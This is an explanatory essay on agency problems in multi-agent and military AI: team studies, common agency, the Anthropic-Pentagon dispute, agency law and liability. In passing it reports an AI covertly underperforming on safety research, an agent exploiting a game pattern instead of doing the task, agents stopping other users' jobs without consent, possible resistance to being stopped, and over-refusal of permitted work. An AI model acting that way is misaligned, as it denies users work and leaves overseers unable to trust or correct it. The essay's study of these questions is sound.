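Agents also give worse orders when they don't know what their subordinates can do. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a planning agent gave orders to other agents without seeing the definitions of their tools. In a preliminary test, the other agents carried out only about 25% of its orders to change something exactly as issued. Showing the planner the definitions raised the share to 72%.

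On a set of telecom tasks, one Gemini model working alone succeeded 34% of the time, while a team of agents succeeded 12% of the time. A single agent that planned and reviewed its own work succeeded 36% of the time, so the extra planning did not cause the team's poor result. The cause was either the division of work among the agents or the team planner's lack of tool definitions. An operator can fix the second problem more easily, by making sure each agent in a chain knows what the agents below it can do.

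Information can also get lost when agents confer as equals. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly, but groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36% of the time.

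*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* finds that teams tend to average the views of experts and non-experts, and that larger teams do this more. Suppose one patrol agent has a clear view of a boat and puts the chance that it is a raider at 90%, while three others with poor views say 30%. Their average is 45%, and with nine others instead of three it would be 36%. But the paper also finds that averaging makes teams more robust against hostile members. If an opponent had taken control of the agent reporting 90%, averaging would have limited that agent's effect on the team's estimate.

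An operator would rather have agents that learn which sources to trust. Anthropic tested this by giving an agent reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. It did not warn the agent that any source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar by comparing them. On a route-choosing task, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed at about 85% as the rate of lying rose, while the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%.

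### The team problem

When agents share one result, each may put in too little effort. In 1982 Holmström analysed teams whose members choose their effort privately and divide what they jointly produce. A member who works harder does all the extra work but receives only a share of what it adds.

Suppose each member of a team can work hard at a personal cost of 30, adding 100 to the team's output, which the members divide equally. In a team of two, a member who works hard gets 50 of the added output, which is more than the effort costs. In a team of five, the member gets only 20, so nobody works hard, and the team forgoes a surplus of 5 × (100 − 30) = 350.

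Holmström showed that no way of dividing the whole output among the members solves this problem in general. An outsider can solve it by paying each member 100 if output reaches the full 500 and nothing otherwise. A member who shirks while the others work then loses 100 to save 30. An opponent weakens this remedy because the members lose their pay whenever the opponent spoils the result. If that happens in more than 70% of missions, the expected reward for effort falls below 30 and everybody stops working.

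Malenfant based the hazard game on this theory. In the full version, both players are AI agents, and an agent that uncovers its partner's hazard must also post a warning, which the partner must heed. With a fee of 0.10, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents succeeded every time, Claude Opus 4.8 pairs 78% of the time, Muse Spark 1.1 pairs 22% and Claude Fable 5 pairs never. Fable 5 nearly always helped when a scripted partner ensured that its help would work. In the full game, it paid to uncover the hazard in only 27% of cases and conveyed the information in 2%. Only about half of its replies followed the game's format rules.

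The fee at which helping stops being worthwhile depends on whether an agent maximizes its own payoff or the pair's. Each agent gets 0.65 minus the fee if both help and 0.35 if neither does, so the pair gains from helping as long as the fee is below 0.30. But an agent that expects its partner's warning anyway does better by not helping once the fee exceeds 0.15. Sol still helped in 70% of cases at a fee of 0.30, but in only 4% at 0.40. Two copies of Sol thus behaved more like a coordinated pair than like the members of Holmström's team.

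Malenfant also developed a method for revising agents' instructions that gives credit for help only if the help makes a difference no matter where the hazard is hidden. Muse had earlier learned to exploit a pattern in the game instead of uncovering hazards. With the new method, both Muse and Opus consistently uncovered and reported hazards, even after the pattern changed.

### Diffusion of responsibility

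A team can neglect something important even if no member gains by neglecting it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could meet both requirements on the test data, because treating 27 patients out of 100 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

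The teams' programs generally missed more cases than a single agent's. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Two less capable models showed gaps of 5 points or less. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from the same team's behavior on another task.

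Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and tested the whole program less often than single agents did. When they noticed harm, they more often ignored it or left it to someone else. Across all the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference fell to about 4 points, which could be due to chance, once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked less well for the news task.

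Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to name one agent safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write a document stating the safety requirements. On the sepsis task, the lead alone raised the team's score by about 26 points, the document alone by 15, and the two together by 32. The document did not make agents test more, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts of the program.

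The comparison treats the single agent's balance between safety and cost as correct. An operator with different priorities might prefer the team's balance, so the gap is not always an agency cost. But the lapses in checking would worry any operator. If eight agents each defend one part of a network, an intruder can hide in a connection that none of them defends. A lead agent with authority over the whole network could check that connection, but it would also be the most valuable agent for an opponent to deceive or disable.

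### One agent for each user

Agents on friendly terms can also interfere with one another when each serves a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single agent that served everyone. The users shared a scarce resource, such as a computing budget, a queue for software changes or a clinic's calendar. The table shows the value achieved as a share of the best possible. For the clinic, it shows the share of urgent patients booked in time without leaving a displaced patient unbooked.

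| Shared resource | Opus 5, one shared agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one shared agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The separate agents in the table could communicate. When they couldn't, they achieved only 7% and 2% of the best value in the computing budget case. In the clinic, though, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

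Larger teams were more passive. As the number of agents sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents had a different fault. They stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a commander who saw only the total score might miss that one unit's agent was taking resources from another's.

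In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and bookings, and one user had a special request. In at least 94% of cases, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. The agents honoured the request much more often when they had seen it.

The best remedy depended on the cause. A team lead helped with the computing budget, where nobody was setting priorities. In the clinic, telling agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what they heard raised success to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, above the shared agent's scores. Letting only a lead place the final order did not help the group bookings. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings with Opus 5, about 46% succeeded with no change, 47% with a lead, and 73% when software blocked orders until the agent had read its messages.

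Allied commanders whose agents compete for the same refuelling aircraft could share one agent, although having several principals creates other problems. Or they could keep separate agents and require each to read its allies' messages before claiming the aircraft. That rule would need a limit on how many messages an agent must read, because an opponent who got into the channel could otherwise flood it and keep every agent waiting.

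## Several masters and legal responsibility

An agent that serves several allied commanders has to decide whose needs come first. Economists call it common agency when one agent serves several principals whose interests differ. Most AI agents are in this position even if only one operator uses them, because the provider has trained the model to do some things and refuse others.

### Common agency

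Suppose a guard can watch either the north dock or the south dock. The guard is worth 10 to the firm at the north dock and 8 to the firm at the south dock. Either firm could hire the guard for 1 if it had no rival. With both bidding, the northern firm has to offer just over 8. The guard still goes where the work is worth most, but the rivalry has raised the price about eightfold.

Two principals can also pay too little. Suppose the guard will stay awake all night only for a payment of at least 12, and that this protects both docks, a benefit worth 10 to each firm. The firms would gain by splitting the payment, but neither would pay 12 alone, so the guard will sleep if each waits for the other to contribute.

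Bernheim and Whinston worked out the general theory in *Common Agency* (1986). Each principal offers its own rewards, and the agent takes the action that is best for it under the combined offers. They proved that principals acting separately get the action they would have chosen together only if cooperating would have got them the ideal action without any agency cost. So where hidden action would hurt principals even if they cooperated, acting separately hurts them more.

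The provider influences an AI agent through training and terms of use, and the operator influences it through instructions, permissions and resources. The state gives orders to the operator if the operator is an armed force, and can attach conditions to what it buys from the provider. The law is not a principal, but it limits what each principal may ask. Because the agent takes no bids and training comes first, an operator can't outbid a provider as the northern firm outbid its rival. It can only choose another model or persuade the provider to change the current one.

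A closer parallel to the sleeping guard is a test of how the patrol agent behaves under jamming. The test might cost 12 and be worth 10 each to the provider and the navy. Each may leave it to the other, even though it is worth more to them together than it costs.

### Open limits and disloyalty

A soldier can refuse to shoot prisoners without being disloyal. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, points out that armed forces ask officers and soldiers to use independent judgement in very narrow circumstances, so that one illegal order cannot cause a catastrophe. If machines replace those people, a hacker or coup plotter who gained control at the top could take over much of the force. One safeguard he describes is for lower-level systems to refuse orders on narrow grounds such as legality. He expects commanders to resist this because it restricts their control,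 but to welcome measures that authenticate their orders because those protect it.

An agent can follow its provider's limits and still be loyal to the operator if the operator knows about those limits before relying on it, and if the agent refuses openly so that the operator can find another way. A disloyal agent hides what it is doing. It may work badly while appearing to try, falsify its report, or favour another party. By this test, GPT-6 Astra breached its loyalty when it did poor work on safety research without saying so, whatever the cause, but openly refusing the work would not have been a breach.

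An open limit can still block work that the provider never meant to forbid, because a trained model does not apply it perfectly. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 requests ask for a forbidden use, and that the model refuses 9 of those 10 along with 1% of the permitted requests. It will refuse about 100 permitted requests, which make up 92% of its refusals. An opponent who learned what triggers a refusal could also try to make permitted tasks look like forbidden ones.

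### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's Claude had been in federal use since 2024, and the company won its first direct contract with the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) in 2025. Anthropic and the department then negotiated over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. According to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that if Anthropic did not drop the exceptions, he might either invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security, or designate it a supply-chain risk.

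On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do business with the company, but that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. The formal letters, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes. A&O Shearman's *DoW And Anthropic Showdown Continues* (2026) explains that only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges under one of them. Anthropic therefore sued both there and in California.

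On the question of who commands, the department argues that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose. Emil Michael told CNBC that the department had come to depend on a provider that wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation", as quoted in Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026). The department did depend on the provider. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, through Maven, in the war with Iran. In Fox News' *Pentagon’s AI battle*, a Pentagon veteran agreed that no company should hold a veto over national defence, but insisted that a human must stay in the kill chain.

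Anthropic considered the two uses unsafe and says that the government punished it for publicly defending its position. In its October petition to the appeals court, Anthropic argues that the department did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The company also warns that the law, as the court reads it, gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

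The courts have disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on four of five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. She accepted that the department may choose its suppliers, but found that it had retaliated against the company for protected speech. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* adds that she found no backdoor into models deployed on national security systems and considered Claude no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also found a genuine fear of sabotage hard to reconcile with the earlier threat to compel the company to supply its technology.

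On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority pointed to restrictions trained into Claude, which had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

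The majority and the dissent focused on different features of the same limit. Anthropic had announced its two exceptions, so they don't amount to disloyalty in the sense above. But once even an announced limit is trained into a model, it can be hard to predict exactly where the model will apply it, and an operator in combat has good reason to care about that. Agency theory therefore supports the department's freedom to buy from someone else, which Lin did not dispute. It gives much less support for treating the provider as a saboteur, and it can't settle what Congress meant by a supply-chain risk. Changing providers would not remove the problem, because every provider's training leaves dispositions that the operator cannot fully see.

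Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials supported the request a week later, in a brief arguing that the department had announced its decision first and found reasons afterwards. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. The petition appeared to be still pending in early December. Meanwhile the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

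### Armed forces as agents

The department is also an agent, since it acts for an elected government. In 1957 the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that a state should give its officers professional independence in return for complete obedience to the constitutional order. In *Armed Servants* (2003), Peter Feaver recast the relationship between civilians and the armed forces as a principal-agent problem. Civilians choose how closely to monitor officers, and officers choose whether to "work", by doing what the civilians want in the way they want, or to "shirk". Even a hard-working officer is shirking if he inflates the estimated cost of an operation to prevent it.

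In a simple version, suppose an officer gains 10 by shirking, civilians discover 60% of such cases, and they punish half of those they discover. The officer will work only if punishment costs more than

10 ÷ (0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 33.

Closer monitoring therefore achieves little if civilians rarely punish what they find.

Feaver also held that civilians have a right to be wrong. In a democracy, officers who know more than the president must still obey a lawful order they think foolish. Dessein's case for leaving decisions to a better-informed agent is based only on the quality of the decision, so it leaves out this right.

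Theo Lipsky, a US Army officer who teaches at West Point, argued in War on the Rocks in November 2026 that AI adds a second alignment problem. The state must keep its armed forces aligned with the constitution, and somebody must also align the AI systems those forces use. According to a summary by Lebanon24, Lipsky sees strong similarities between the two problems. Armed forces and AI systems can both do society great harm, need some independence to be useful, are hard to monitor, and must be judged largely by how they perform in training. But AI systems are not subject to the constitutional order in the way officers are.

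Lipsky compares the US Constitution with the constitution Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour, and finds that Anthropic's concentrates on values and lacks a strict division of powers. The department could write operating instructions for AI systems that reflect the law and its own policies. Or it could work with companies to train military models on a separate framework, which Lipsky considers more ambitious.

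The second proposal would reduce the conflict between provider and operator, but it could remove an independent check. If the armed forces alone wrote the framework, the people at the top could decide which orders a machine may refuse. Torges fears this concentration of control. Lipsky recognises that civilian leaders might misuse military AI, and suggests a temporary oversight body modelled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put nuclear weapons development under a civilian commission and congressional supervision.

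### What agency law asks of an agent

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on the economic theory of agency and the much older law of agency to work out what people should demand of AI agents. Kolt uses the law only as a guide. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the leading summary of American agency law, a computer program is an instrument of the person using it and cannot at present be an agent, so the duties below do not bind an AI system.

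A human agent must tell the principal about facts that the principal would want to know. Kolt doubts that anyone can say what an AI agent "knows", since researchers cannot yet reliably determine this from a model. One reply is that the law could use an objective test based on what a competent agent would have reported, given the inputs the AI agent received. Kolt notes that AI agents can keep far more detailed records than people. Such records would make the test easier to apply, but it would still fail if the inputs were not preserved.

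Discretion is harder to regulate. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't specify which customers the agent may target or how. Under agency law, an agent should interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes ask for clarification. But asking takes time, and the patrol vessel can't ask while its link is jammed. If an agent can't reach the principal in an emergency and must act to protect the principal's interests, the law at least allows it to appoint a subagent.

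The duty of loyalty forbids a human agent to profit secretly from the principal's business, help the other side of a deal, compete with the principal, or misuse confidential information. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But profit-seeking companies build them, so an agent could serve its provider at the user's expense even if it has no interests of its own. He considers presuming that an agent is disloyal until it explains how its action served the user. This would help only if the explanation could be checked, because an agent that can bluff about its chances of success can also make up a plausible explanation for its actions.

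Loyalty is more complicated still under common agency, where one agent serves several principals. The law lets an agent serve principals with conflicting interests if they all consent, but Kolt thinks it impractical to get consent from the thousands or millions of people who may use one popular system. A navy and its provider could settle most conflicts in a contract because they are only two parties.

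### Fast, opaque and impossible to punish

Kolt doubts that the three usual remedies, incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well on AI agents. A bonus appeals to self-interest, which an AI agent may not have, and his doubt is supported by the experiments in which offering models money did not improve their work. Designers could build in a desire for money, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, which incentives cannot give them. The best reply is to aim the incentives at providers, which care about money and reputation and can retrain the model.

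Monitoring becomes difficult when an agent acts faster than people can read. Kolt cites the paradox, noted by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, that people are supposed to oversee systems meant to outperform them. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they may share the faults of the agents they watch. But a supervisor doesn't need to see every action. Reviewing a random sample will usually expose a common fault, though it is likely to miss a rare one.

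Enforcement normally means dismissing the agent, imposing a legal penalty or damaging its reputation. Stopping an AI agent in the middle of a battle may harm the operator, and a capable agent might resist. It also has no savings to lose and does not fear prison or feel shame. But punishment also prevents harm by removing the offender, and that works on machines. When a provider corrects a model, it corrects every copy that receives the update, whereas dismissing one careless officer does not correct the others. Courts cannot imprison a company either, but they have long deterred companies by fining them and holding their managers to account.

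### Who should pay

Kolt describes a problem of "many hands", in which designers, deployers and users all contribute to what an AI agent does. Agency law often bases a principal's liability on how much control it had. Applied to AI, that rule would reward operators for controlling their agents less. Treating the agent as a tool avoids this, because a person can't escape blame for a tool by showing that nobody was controlling it.

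Negligence law offers a way to divide responsibility. Under a test from a 1947 American case, a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose false identity signals would lead each navy's patrol agents to do $400,000 of damage a year. A navy can prevent 80% of this for $50,000 by having its vessels check every signal against their cameras. The provider can prevent half of whatever damage remains by retraining the model for $250,000 a year.

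The camera check saves each navy $320,000, so a navy that omits it is negligent. Once the checks are in place, retraining would cost more than the $40,000 it would save a single navy, but less than the $400,000 it would save ten navies in total. Making only the provider liable would give the navies no reason to install the cheap check, and making only the navies liable would weaken the provider's reason to retrain.

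American military suppliers also have a special defence. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a supplier can avoid liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. It is doubtful how far this covers a general-purpose model, because no specification states precisely how such a model will behave. The warning requirement is easier to apply and gives a provider good reason to disclose bad test results.

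### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 is the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons. It requires rigorous and realistic testing, and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*). It does not require a person to approve each strike. The January 2023 version also requires weapons to work against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it should stop or request further instructions.

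That version of the directive leaves out unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities. An unarmed patrol vessel could therefore ram a boat without violating the directive, and the directive would not cover an agent of the kind planned under ECHOTRIBBLE. It also governs conduct inside the department and does not give victims a right to compensation.

According to Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, a June 2026 national security memorandum ordered a rewrite of the 2023 text so that systems respect the chain of command. Anyone relying on the 2023 wording may need to check whether a replacement is in force.

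### Command responsibility

Under international criminal law, commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, commanders are guilty only if they knew of the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

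Lawyers wrote this doctrine for human subordinates. An AI agent can't form the intent that a war crime usually requires, so there may be no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. A commander can still be directly guilty, for example by deploying a weapon knowing that it will attack civilians. The difficult cases are those in which the commander did not understand the machine. In the Patriot accidents of 2003, people were in the loop, but automation was part of the reason they did not understand the system (CNAS, 2026). The Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian’s The Alignment Problem* warns that neural networks also make it hard to trace a harmful result to its cause, and so to decide who is accountable.

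A state's responsibility is simpler. Under international law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even when they exceed their orders, and nobody has to prove that any individual was guilty.

### A false signal in the strait

Suppose the patrol vessel's link fails again, and the other navy broadcasts a false identity that marks a fishing boat as a known raider. The agent's orders allow it to follow at a distance. Instead it cuts across the boat's path, and the collision injures two of the crew.

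If the collision broke international law, the commander's government would be responsible to the other state even if the agent had disobeyed. But it might owe less because the other state's deception had contributed to the harm.

Within the navy, the important question is why the vessel could do something its orders forbade. If the limit was only written in the agent's instructions, the navy was relying on the model to follow it. Software outside the model could have blocked the manoeuvre, whatever identity the boat appeared to have. The provider would share the blame if it knew that the model treated broadcast identities as genuine and had not warned the navy.

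The commander is unlikely to be a war criminal, since this was a mistake in peacetime, but could still lose the command. The US Navy dismissed the captains of two destroyers after collisions in 2017. A fair inquiry would judge the commander by what a careful officer could have known that night, and a good deception may fool a careful officer. It would judge a second collision a month later more harshly if the commander had left the agent's permissions unchanged after seeing it accept a false identity, because the commander would have known the risk.

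All of this depends on the agent's log. Suppose the injured crew claim $1 million, and their chance of proving fault is 60% if the log survives and 10% if it doesn't. Losing the log would then save the operator $500,000 on average. A court could remove that advantage by presuming fault whenever the operator cannot produce a record. Operators would object that an opponent can destroy a record too, so the rule would be fairest where the vessel could have kept a protected copy on board.
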